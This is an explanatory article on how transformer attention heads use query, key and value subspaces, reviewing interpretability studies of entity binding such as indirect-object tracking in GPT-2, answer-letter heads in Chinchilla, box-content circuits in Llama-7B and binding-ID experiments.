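# Query, key and value subspaces in attention heads, and how to read entity bindings from them

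## How attention heads use queries, keys and values, and what binding requires

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer updates these vectors, and the model predicts what comes next from the last token's final vector. Attention heads move information between tokens, while the rest of the network processes each token separately. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, and the largest models have thousands. For each token, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. How well a token's query matches an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value the head passes to the later one.

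Since 2021, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computation a trained network performs, have examined what information these vectors carry. A piece of information usually occupies a subspace (a few directions in a space of a hundred or several thousand dimensions) rather than a single number. The relevant information here is *binding*, the fact that a particular entity and attribute in a text belong together.

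### What the box prompt demands

Suppose a model is given this prompt: *The hat is in box O. The jam is in box Z. The map is in box H. Which box is the jam in?* The correct answer is Z. If the hat and the jam swap boxes, the answer becomes O, but the prompt still contains the same words. A model therefore cannot find the answer from only a record of which words occurred. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) use a similar prompt in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They note that a model must bind the container to its content to complete "Box Z contains the".

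Prompts like this are the easy cases in a test that Kim and Schuster devised in 2023. As *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes it, the test lists the contents of seven boxes, gives between one and twelve operations that change them, then asks what each box holds. When no operation changes the box in question, the model can copy the answer from the opening description, and the only difficulty is finding the right place to copy from.

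Word order limits the possible solutions. In these models, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. In the second sentence, "jam" comes before Z, so the "jam" position cannot encode Z, but the Z position can encode "jam". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) summarises earlier experiments indicating that models collect information about the whole pair at its last entity token. The reverse question, "What is in box Z?", remains difficult because the answer is at the earlier token, which never received the letter.

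For the jam question, the final token of the prompt must carry information that singles out one pair, and the Z token must carry information that matches it. The match could use the identity of the jam (a *lexical match*) or its place in the sequence, second of three (an *ordering ID*). Both lead to Z in this prompt, which is why much of the research consists of finding inputs where they lead to different boxes.

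### From the residual stream to a head's output

Write $x_i$ for the *residual stream* at token $i$, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. It has $d_{\text{model}}$ entries, which may mean hundreds in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the update for one layer in two steps:

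$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Attention and the MLP only add to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and lets a component write information to one subspace for a much later component to read.

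A head begins with three learned matrices, each with $d_{\text{head}}$ rows and $d_{\text{model}}$ columns. The head dimension $d_{\text{head}}$ is small, often 64 or 128.

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The *attention score* is the scaled dot product of a query and a key, and the softmax turns the scores for one query into positive weights that sum to one:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

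The condition $m \le i$ restricts the sum to the token itself and earlier ones. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and maps the result back to the size of the residual stream:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Terminology varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues use "attention score" for the weight $A_{ij}$ after the softmax, while others use "attention logit" for $s_{ij}$.

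Using separate keys and values, rather than one vector for both, lets training shape keys for finding information and values for the information to be retrieved. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare this to a book with an index. The index entries help a reader find a page but don't explain the subject, which is covered in the text on that page.

As a small example, suppose $d_{\text{head}} = 2$ and the query at the end of the box prompt is $q = (2, 1)$, and ignore every earlier token except the three box letters.

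| Token | Key | $q \cdot k$ | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | (1, 0) |
| Z | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.87 | (0, 1) |
| H | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.71 | 0.03 | (−1, 0) |

The weighted average of the values is (0.08, 0.87), which is close to the value at Z. Adding the same constant to all three scores would not change the weights. A query feature that contributes equally to every key's score therefore has no effect on where the head attends, however large it is.

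The formulas above leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling that models apply each time a component reads the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show that one can absorb most of it into the neighbouring matrices, leaving one scaling factor per token. This factor changes the size of the values a head reads, but not which directions it reads.

### The QK and OV circuits

Substituting the definitions of query and key into their dot product gives

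$$q_i^\top k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \left( W_Q^\top W_K \right) x_j$$

The matrix in brackets, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, defines the *query-key (QK) circuit*. It takes two residual-stream vectors and returns a number, and it is linear in each of them, which is what mathematicians mean by a bilinear form. The same substitution for the output gives

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \left( W_O W_V \right) x_j$$

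and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ defines the *output-value (OV) circuit*. (Papers that treat $x$ as a row vector, as Zhang and colleagues do, write the same matrices as $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$.) Queries, keys and values have dropped out of both expressions. For Elhage and colleagues this was much of the attraction: the QK circuit fixes where a head attends and the OV circuit fixes what it moves, and one can study either alone.

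Both matrices are large, $d_{\text{model}}$ by $d_{\text{model}}$, but their rank is low. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and a product can never have a higher rank than either factor. $W_K$ has only $d_{\text{head}}$ rows, so $W_{QK}$ has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$. $W_{OV}$ also has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, because its output is computed from a value vector of that length. In a model with 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream and 128 in each head, at least 3,968 independent directions in the residual stream at the Z token have no effect on a given head's key.

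This separation limits what a head can do, and Elhage and colleagues found the limit in the behaviour of small models. If one head attends from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", and so makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because what the head copies from "keep" does not depend on the word it is copying to. Likewise, in the box prompt, a head's query can affect only how much weight Z gets against O and H, so information specific to the jam can affect the head's output only through those weights.

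### Why one head is not enough

In the first layer, the residual stream at Z contains little beyond the embedding of the letter. The key at Z is the same whether the box contains the jam or the hat, so no query for "jam" could pick it out. Some earlier component must put information about the pair at the Z position. Elhage and colleagues call the general pattern *composition*, in which a head in an early layer adds its output to the residual stream and a head in a later layer reads it.

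The output can enter the later head through its key, its query or its value. Suppose a first head attends from the letter Z (token $j$) to "jam" (token $m$) with weight $A^{(1)}_{jm}$. It adds $A^{(1)}_{jm} W^{(1)}_{OV} x_m$ to the residual stream at Z. When a second head compares the final token $i$ with Z, their dot product now contains the term

$$A^{(1)}_{jm}\; x_i^\top\, W^{(2)}_{QK}\, W^{(1)}_{OV}\, x_m$$

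which relates the final token to the jam, even though the second head is scoring the letter. This is K-composition. In Q-composition the first head's output enters on the other side, for instance by moving "jam" from the question to the final token. V-composition leaves the second head's attention alone and changes what it copies. It amounts to a single virtual head with the OV matrix $W^{(2)}_{OV} W^{(1)}_{OV}$.

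A minimal circuit for the box prompt would use the first two kinds. One head copies jam to Z, another copies jam from the question to the final token, and a third matches the two copies and copies the letter there. Real models may work differently, and could match on order instead.

The best-known case of K-composition is the *induction head*, which Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer model without MLPs. When a token occurs a second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first occurrence and copies it. It can do this because a first-layer head has already added information about the previous token to each position, and the induction head's keys use that information. The induction heads kept working on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token.

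To measure how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues took the size of the product matrix relative to its factors. For K-composition this is

$$\frac{\lVert W^{(2)}_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^{(2)}_{QK} \rVert_F \, \lVert W^{(1)}_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They subtracted the amount that random matrices of the same shape would give. Their original diagram turned out to contain a software error. The corrected one kept the link between previous-token head and induction heads, and showed two induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The box prompt needs at least that much reach, since "jam" and "Z" are four words apart.

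These matrix products cover only the direct path from one head to the next. In full-size models, the information may also pass through MLPs. Because MLPs are nonlinear, no product of attention matrices describes that path.

### Three places where a subspace can lie

To claim that a subspace carries a binding, we need to specify which space the subspace is in. Three spaces are relevant to where a head attends: the residual stream, with $d_{\text{model}}$ dimensions, and the head's query and key spaces, with $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions each. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, but each has its own query space.

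The projection matrices link these spaces. If $u$ is a direction in a head's key space, then

$$u^\top k_j = u^\top W_K x_j = (W_K^\top u)^\top x_j$$

so reading a key along $u$ is the same as reading the residual stream along $W_K^\top u$. The link in the other direction is looser. A feature may be plain to see in the residual stream at Z and still be missing from a particular head's key, because $W_K$ maps its direction to zero.

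Query space and key space have the same number of coordinates, but a result in *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) is evidence against treating them as one space. For 9,512 heads in fourteen open models, O'Desky computed the symmetric part of the QK matrix, which is the part that stays the same when the two input vectors trade places. In every head it had exactly $2d_{\text{head}}$ nonzero eigenvalues, half of them negative. That many are possible only if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ read no residual-stream direction in common. Almost any two matrices of these shapes would give the same result, so it reflects the architecture and is not evidence about what training did. It does mean that "jam" at the final token and "jam" at the Z token can lie along quite different directions in the residual stream and still produce a high score.

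Elhage and colleagues list queries and keys among the activations without a privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture favours their individual coordinates over any other set of axes. In the numerical example, doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving the first coordinate of every key would leave all the scores unchanged.

### Tools for finding and testing a subspace

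**Projection** splits a vector into the part inside a subspace and the part outside. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are $r$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then $P = UU^\top$ is the projector, $Px$ is the part of $x$ inside, and $x - Px$ is the part outside. In the example, projecting onto the first axis turns the key at Z into (2, 0) and the key at O into (0, 0).

**Principal component analysis** (PCA) subtracts the mean from a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two or three directions often reveals clusters. However, PCA doesn't account for how the model uses each direction. For example, keys may vary greatly along a direction in which every query has zero component, and that variation doesn't affect any attention score.

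**Singular value decomposition** (SVD) works on a matrix and so can deal with both sides of a comparison at once. It writes any matrix as

$$M = U \Sigma V^\top = \sum_a \sigma_a\, u_a v_a^\top$$

with perpendicular directions $u_a$ on the left, perpendicular directions $v_a$ on the right, and a singular value $\sigma_a \ge 0$ that gives the strength of each pair. What the directions mean depends on the matrix. For $W_{QK}$, both sets lie in the residual stream. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead decompose a $d_{\text{head}}$ by $d_{\text{head}}$ matrix that they build from products of queries and keys, so their left directions lie in query space and their right directions in key space. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. Measured data are noisy and few singular values come out at exactly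 zero, so Lee and colleagues count how many it takes to reach 99% of the squared Frobenius norm.

All of these describe vectors. To find out whether a model uses what they describe, researchers perform **interchange interventions**, also called activation patching. They run the model on an original input and a counterfactual input, replace an internal vector in the first run with the corresponding vector from the second, and see how the output changes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trace the method to 2020 papers by Vig and by Geiger.

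A patching experiment can show what a vector encodes if the counterfactual is chosen so that each possibility leads to a different answer. Here the original is still the box prompt, with the answer Z, and the counterfactual is *The map is in box B. The jam is in box C. The hat is in box D. Which box is the map in?* We copy the final token's residual stream from the counterfactual run into the original run, at a layer before the model has retrieved a letter. If that vector encodes "the first pair", the model should answer O. If it encodes "map", the model should answer H, where the map is in the original. An answer of B would mean that the vector already held the letter, and Z would mean that the patch had no effect.

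Replacing a whole vector moves everything in it. To test a subspace, one replaces only the part inside:

$$\tilde{k} = k + P(k' - k)$$

Lee and colleagues apply this to two keys from the same prompt, so that each receives the other's component. In the numerical example, exchanging the first coordinates of the keys at O and Z raises the weight on O from 0.10 to 0.96 and lowers the weight on Z from 0.87 to 0.03. If the second coordinates are exchanged instead, Z still has the larger weight, at 0.96. So the first axis carries what distinguishes Z from O for this query. In a real head, any large enough change might disturb attention, so Lee and colleagues compare their results with those from random subspaces of the same dimension. A shift in one head's attention may not change the model's answer, because many heads contribute to the prediction.

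### Rotary positions and shared keys

Two features of current models complicate the formulas. The first is how they represent position. Older models added a position vector to each token's embedding, so position was present in the residual stream from the start. Most current ones use rotary position embedding (RoPE), from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. RoPE divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$, the dot product becomes

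$$(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

which depends on position only through the distance between the tokens. Each pair of coordinates has its own speed. With the constants of Su and colleagues and a head dimension of 128, the fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000.

A head therefore no longer has a single QK matrix but a different one, $W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K$, at each distance. *SVD-Attention* (2026) notes that the rotation adds no rank and cannot make a head read a direction that $W_Q$ or $W_K$ does not already span. It uses the unrotated matrix for Llama-2-7B as an approximation. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) offers some support for this approximation. In an experiment with known features, those that did not depend on position ended up in the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, and the singular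 vectors of the unrotated matrix still aligned with them. This evidence does not cover features that depend on distance. Anyone who reports a query or key subspace should state whether it applies before or after the rotation.

RoPE encodes position by rotating queries and keys, and adds no position vector to the residual stream that the model could copy. If the residual stream at Z encodes "second", the model must therefore have computed it.

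The other complication is *grouped-query attention*, which *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced to make text generation faster. When generating text, a model must load the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step. Grouped-query attention reduces this load by having several query heads share one key head and one value head. In a large T5 model, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 seconds to 0.28, while the average score over seven datasets fell from 47.2 to 47.1. *HydraHead* (2026) describes the scheme as the predominant one in modern language models.

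In binding experiments, editing a key can affect more heads than editing a query. Mistral-Small, one of the models in O'Desky's sample, has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each key head. Editing a query affects one head, while editing a key changes the scores of all four, which may read the key in different subspaces.

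## First evidence that heads match items by position or identity, 2022 to 2023

A model can solve the box prompt by matching on the jam's identity or on its position in the sequence. Between 2022 and early 2024, three research teams traced how trained models solve similar tasks, and all three found heads that relied on position. The teams worked backwards from the answer, first locating the heads that copy it to the last token, then looking for what makes those heads attend to the right token.

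### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small continues a text that says Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The text doesn't bind an attribute to either name, but the last step is much like that in the box prompt, because a head at the last token has to attend to one of two names and copy it. Mary's logit, the score the model gives that token before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, was on average 3.56 higher than John's, which makes Mary about 35 times as likely.

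To find the heads responsible, the team introduced *path patching*, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only where it reaches a chosen component. Three *name-mover heads* had the largest positive effect on the logits. They attend from the last token to Mary, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name. The team then patched the routes into the name-movers' queries and found four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) that also mattered. These attend from the last token to the second John, and their output lowers the name-movers' attention to the first John. This is an unusual case of Q-composition because the query steers the head away from the wrong name.

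The S-inhibition heads could do this by passing on the name "John" (a *token signal*) or the place where John first appeared (a *position signal*). In an ordinary sentence, both have the same effect. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the token signal and reverses the position signal. Replacing Mary and John with two random names keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. The table gives the logit difference between Mary and John after each patch.

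| Token signal | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| John (unchanged) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary (reversed) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer John. Reversing the token signal alone does not. The six numbers nearly fit a sum,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

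where each $S$ is 1 for an unchanged signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The average error is 7% of the original difference. So position had more than twice the effect of identity, but identity did matter.

The position signal comes from heads that act at the second John and attend to the first John or to the word after it. Patching these heads to reverse position produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name produced less than 8%. Wang and colleagues described this as heads communicating by pointers, since they share the location of a piece of information instead of copying it.

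The meaning of "position" here was unclear. Lengthening the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57), which ruled out a token's absolute position, and the team guessed that the signal was the distance between the two Johns. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) corrected this guess in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. Using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few interpretable directions, they found that the signal encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and", which with two names amounts to whether it came first or second.

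Later work also distinguishes the two signals. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, treat position and token as variables that a method should be able to locate inside a model, and they include newer models such as Llama-3.1 8B. The list of heads involved was less certain from the start. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Mueller and colleagues also warn that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models.

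### Answer letters in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same approach on a model several hundred times larger in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They studied how Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, answers multiple-choice exam questions. Each prompt lists four options labelled A to D, and the model must give the letter of the correct one. The 70-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

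The team ranked every head and MLP by how much its output directly raised the correct letter's logit relative to the average logit of the four answer letters. Forty-five components, 32 of them heads, accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Patching all 45 from a prompt with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on that answer. Some of the heads always attended to the same letter, and some attended to all four about equally. Others, the *correct-letter heads*, attended from the last token to the letter of the correct option and copied it.

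The correct-letter heads cannot find the letter by matching the text of the answer, because the letter C comes before the text of option C and so its key contains nothing about that text. Lieberum and colleagues found heads in earlier layers, called *content gatherers*, that attend from the last token to the end of the correct option's text and feed into the correct-letter heads' queries. Somewhere along this route, the model must convert information about an option into information that identifies its letter.

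To see what that information was, the team collected each correct-letter head's queries at the last token and its keys at the four letters, over 1,024 prompts. They split each vector into its mean and a remainder, $q = \bar{q} + \delta q$ and $k = \bar{k} + \delta k$, so that

$$q \cdot k = \bar{q}\cdot\bar{k} + \delta q\cdot\bar{k} + \bar{q}\cdot\delta k + \delta q\cdot\delta k$$

The first two terms are equal for all four letters, so they cannot favour one over another. The third could identify the answer if the keys alone encoded it, for instance if the key at D recorded that none of the earlier options was right. In practice only the last term distinguished the correct letter, so the head needs information from both the query and the key.

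The team then pooled the remainders of the queries and keys, applied SVD and kept three directions, which held roughly 65 to 80% of the variance, depending on the head. Attention computed from the three-dimensional queries and keys worked as well as attention from the full vectors. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys formed four tight clusters, one for each letter. The queries for a given answer pointed towards the matching cluster but were more spread out than the keys.

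Three dimensions may look like a sign of a simple code for order, but any four distinct labels could produce them. Once the mean is gone, four cluster centres of equal size sum to zero and therefore span at most three dimensions, whether they differ in order or in the letter itself. Lieberum and colleagues had to alter the prompts to tell these apart. They kept the subspace from the A-to-D prompts and repeated the patching:

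- Different separators between the options, or no introductory line, made no significant difference.
- With random capitals such as O, E, B and P as labels, the subspace recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the negative log probability of the correct letter).
- With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct-letter heads paid the numbers almost no attention.

Absolute position was an unlikely explanation, because the patching worked between prompts of different lengths. With random capitals as labels, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly their old directions but lay closer to the mean. This fits either a code that is partly "Nth item in a list" and partly specific to the letters A to D, or a pure list code that is weaker for unusual labels, since the model has presumably seen far more lists that run A, B, C, D than X, P, B, G. The experiments don't settle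 which. A three-dimensional value subspace built from A to D failed for other labels, as one would expect if values carry the letter to be copied.

Later papers kept the idea of a list code, but also the doubt about how general it is. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), another study of multiple choice, notes that the order-based behaviour does not fully hold for other labels. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) separated place from letter more directly. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a fact off an activation, to identify the winning option, and then shuffled the labels while leaving the options in order. Just after the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's place in the list but not its new letter. Near the answer, they could identify the new letter but not the place. The models seem to choose a place first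 and convert it to a letter later. The degree of separation between place and letter differs between models, though. Shuffling the labels substantially changed the layout of the residual stream at the letters in Qwen3-8B, while in Llama-3.2-3B the order of the options seemed to matter more.

### Box contents in Llama-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity binding directly in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes (*The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q*, and so on) and end with *Box F contains the*. Llama-7B gives the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven objects. Path patching followed by pruning left 72 heads in four groups.

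| Group | Heads | Where they act | What their output encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | F in the list | Unclear |
| Position detectors | 20 | F in the final clause | Position of the object |
| Position transmitters | 7 | Last token | Position of the object |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Last token | The object itself |

The structure readers collect information from their own part of the list. The position detectors move it to the second F, and the transmitters move it to the last token, both through their values. There it enters the queries of the value fetchers, which attend to "apple" and copy it. These 72 heads still reached 66% when every other head was fixed at its average output.

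The labels in the last column come from counterfactual prompts much like the one in the previous section, with separate sets testing for the object's position, the object itself and the box label. For each set, the researchers trained a mask to select the heads that best produced the predicted answer. The masks selected 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors for position, and all 40 value fetchers for the object.

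Further patches of the transmitters narrowed down what "position" meant. Each tested how often the model gave the object that a particular kind of code would predict. With filler text before, after or inside the list, the model still gave the predicted object 34 to 38% of the time, so the heads were probably not counting tokens. The figure fell to 25% when an eighth box was added at the start and the prediction assumed that the model would not count it. An extra box at the end had less effect (31%), as one would expect if the model counts boxes from the start of the list. But changing "is in" to "is not in" for the box in question lowered the figure to 18%, so the signal also depends on how the text relates object and box. Even in the best case, the patches were far from fully controlling the answer.

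Fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data) changed the model's accuracy more than its mechanism. Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, reached 82% on the box task. Using only the original 72 heads, they reached 73% and 72%. Prakash and colleagues also searched each of these models for its own circuit. Both circuits had 175 heads, which included most of the original heads and filled the same four roles. In Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on user conversations, accuracy barely changed (67%) and the original heads accounted for nearly all of it.

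The team also copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into the original Llama-7B while both read the same prompt. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's performance to the fine-tuned level, and copying the transmitters' outputs gave a smaller but substantial gain. Since the original model could use the transmitters' outputs, fine-tuning had evidently not moved the position information to directions that model couldn't read. The larger gain is harder to interpret because a value fetcher's output depends on both where it attends and what it copies, so the improvement could have come from better matching or richer values.

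Position remains part of the explanation, but not all of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to the weak control in the seven-box experiments and find that position best explains the model's behaviour in short lists and near the ends of long ones. In the middle of a list of twenty groups, it accounted for only about 20% of that behaviour.

### How much word order explains

In all three models, the copying head's query carried a small code for which item to take, out of two names, four options or seven boxes. The value carried the content. Dai and colleagues later used PCA to find a code of this kind, the ordering ID, in the residual stream.

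The three studies are good evidence that models can retrieve by order, but much weaker evidence that they tend to do so when they could also match by identity, because the tasks favoured order. In the Llama prompts, the question is what a box contains, which is the harder direction. The key at "apple" cannot contain the box label F, which comes later, so a query for the label would have had nothing to match. The same is true of the answer letters in Chinchilla. Only the sentences about Mary and John allowed both kinds of match at the copying step, and there GPT-2 small used both.

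The three studies also provide more evidence about queries than about keys. Wang and colleagues did not examine the name-movers' keys because they reasoned that the names come too early in the sentence for their keys to contain much about the task. Prakash and colleagues patched the outputs of heads and never examined the keys at the objects. A position code in a query has no effect unless the keys differ in a matching way, but only Lieberum and colleagues measured both queries and keys.

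## Binding vectors in the residual stream: the 2023 experiments and later tests

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) wanted to know what the residual stream contains at an entity and at its attribute that lets a model match the two later. They started with the tokens that answer-retrieving heads read, while the circuit studies had started with the heads.

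The main task gives the model a context with two people and two countries. For example, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. The model must then name the city where one of them lives. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, it has to pick the right country and then recall its capital. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b and 100 such contexts, with a question about each person.

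### A content vector plus a binding vector

The hypothesis is that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, a *binding ID*, which doesn't depend on what the members are. Alice and France get ID 0, and Bob and Thailand get ID 1. When asked about Bob, the model looks up his ID and retrieves the attribute that shares it.

In the simplest version, the labels are vectors that add to the rest of the activation. Write $z$ for the residual-stream vectors at one token, stacked over all layers. For an entity $e$ and an attribute $a$ in pair $k$, the additive model is

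$$z_{E_k} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad z_{A_k} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ is a content vector and $b$ is a binding vector. The two binding vectors of a pair correspond because they share the index $k$, but nothing in the model requires them to be equal.

Such labels would avoid the word-order problem in the box prompt, because "jam" can carry a label that the later Z token also receives. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, conclude from this that an earlier entity token may help retrieve an attribute even if researchers can't decode the attribute from that token.

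### Swapping activations between contexts

If the additive model is right, content and label should be separable. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on a second context, in which, for example, Carol lives in the capital of Italy, and replaced the activation at "France" in the first context with the one at "Italy". They froze the activations at the later names and countries so that the replacement would not change them.

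The two ways of storing a pair predict different answers here. If the model had copied Alice's name to "France", as the minimal circuit for the box prompt copies "jam" to Z, the imported "Italy" would carry Carol's name and would not match a question about Alice. If the token carries only a label, "Italy" has the same ID 0 as "France", and the model should answer that Alice is in Rome.

The second prediction was correct. The model gave the new country a high probability for the first person and still answered correctly about the second. Replacing a name instead of a country also had the predicted effect. When the researchers replaced both, the model matched the new name with the new country, and a question about the old name produced roughly uniform probabilities. They call this property *factorisability*.

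However, each imported activation came from the same place in the order as the one it replaced, so a first item replaced a first item and a second replaced a second. The result is therefore evidence against a copied name, but it's compatible with a code for order. Dai and colleagues later pointed out that the binding ID and the ordering ID are interchangeable when each entity has one attribute. The evidence against a copied name also doesn't extend to every task, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found both positional and lexical signals at entity tokens.

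### Moving tokens without changing the answer

The model could instead match names and countries by their positions in the text. Feng and Steinhardt tested this directly by changing RoPE's rotation angles while leaving the activations unchanged, so that each head computed its scores as if a token were somewhere else. They shifted the two names' apparent positions in small steps until the names had traded places, then did the same with the countries.

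If position had encoded the binding, the full swap would have reversed the answers. The log probabilities for the names hardly changed. Those for the countries shifted slightly towards whichever country had moved to a later position, regardless of whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias unrelated to binding, partly because RoPE tends to reduce attention to distant tokens. Their accuracy measure corrects for it by subtracting each attribute's median log probability over all contexts and questions before picking the highest.

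This *position independence* is narrow, because the experiment changes a token's position at retrieval, after the model has computed the activation. If the residual stream at "Thailand" encodes "second", that information moves with the token. The test is therefore evidence against matching by distance, but not against matching by order.

### Exchanging pairs with mean differences

Neither experiment changes a label while leaving the content alone. For that, Feng and Steinhardt needed the binding vectors themselves, or at least the difference between two of them. They estimated the difference from averages:

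$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0) \approx \text{mean}(z_{A_1}) - \text{mean}(z_{A_0})$$

The content vectors cancel because any country is equally likely to come first or second. With 500 samples for each estimate, the researchers added $\Delta_A(1)$ to the first country and subtracted it from the second. The activation at "France" becomes

$$f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) + \Delta_A(1) = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1)$$

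which gives France the label that matches Bob. The same operation on the names uses $\Delta_E(1)$. The table shows how often the model kept to the original pairing.

| Vectors added | Question about | Countries changed | Names changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean differences | First person | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Mean differences | Second person | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Random directions | First person | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
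| Random directions | Second person | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without any change, accuracy was 0.99 and 1.00. The measure compares only the attributes in the context, so an accuracy of zero means that the model chose the other person's city every time. The last column is the most convincing because the two changes cancelled when made together, as they should if the model's choice depends on whether the labels match. If the added vectors had merely damaged the activations, changing both sides would have done more damage than changing one.

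The random vectors had the same length as the mean differences, so the effect depends on the direction of the change and not just its size. But this control can't show that the whole direction concerns binding, because the mean difference between first and second countries also includes anything else that distinguishes the two positions, whether or not it is useful to the model.

The results for exchanged pairs also held on harder questions. In one task, the model had to work out which city a person lives in and then give the colour that the question assigned to that city's residents. Without any changes, LLaMA-65b scored 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people. Changing one side lowered the scores to between 0.24 and 0.28, and changing both brought them back to 0.71 and 0.77. In another task, each sentence linked a name, a country and a hobby, and the model had to supply one of them from the other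 two. With one side changed, at most 3% of answers matched the original text.

### Other tasks, and an exception

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether different tasks share binding vectors, using contexts with three pairs. They removed the differences between the labels, which lowered accuracy to about chance (0.33), then added differences they had estimated on another task.

| Source of the binding vectors | Accuracy on the capitals task |
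|---|---|
| Capitals task itself | 0.88 |
| Both names first, then both countries | 0.87 |
| People and the food they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| No vectors | 0.30 |
| Random directions | 0.31 |

The second row shows that the binding vectors can't simply mark which sentence a token belongs to, because in that task all the names come before any of the countries, joined by "respectively". The poor result for biographies is less informative, since a biography is usually a whole sentence and its information is spread over many tokens.

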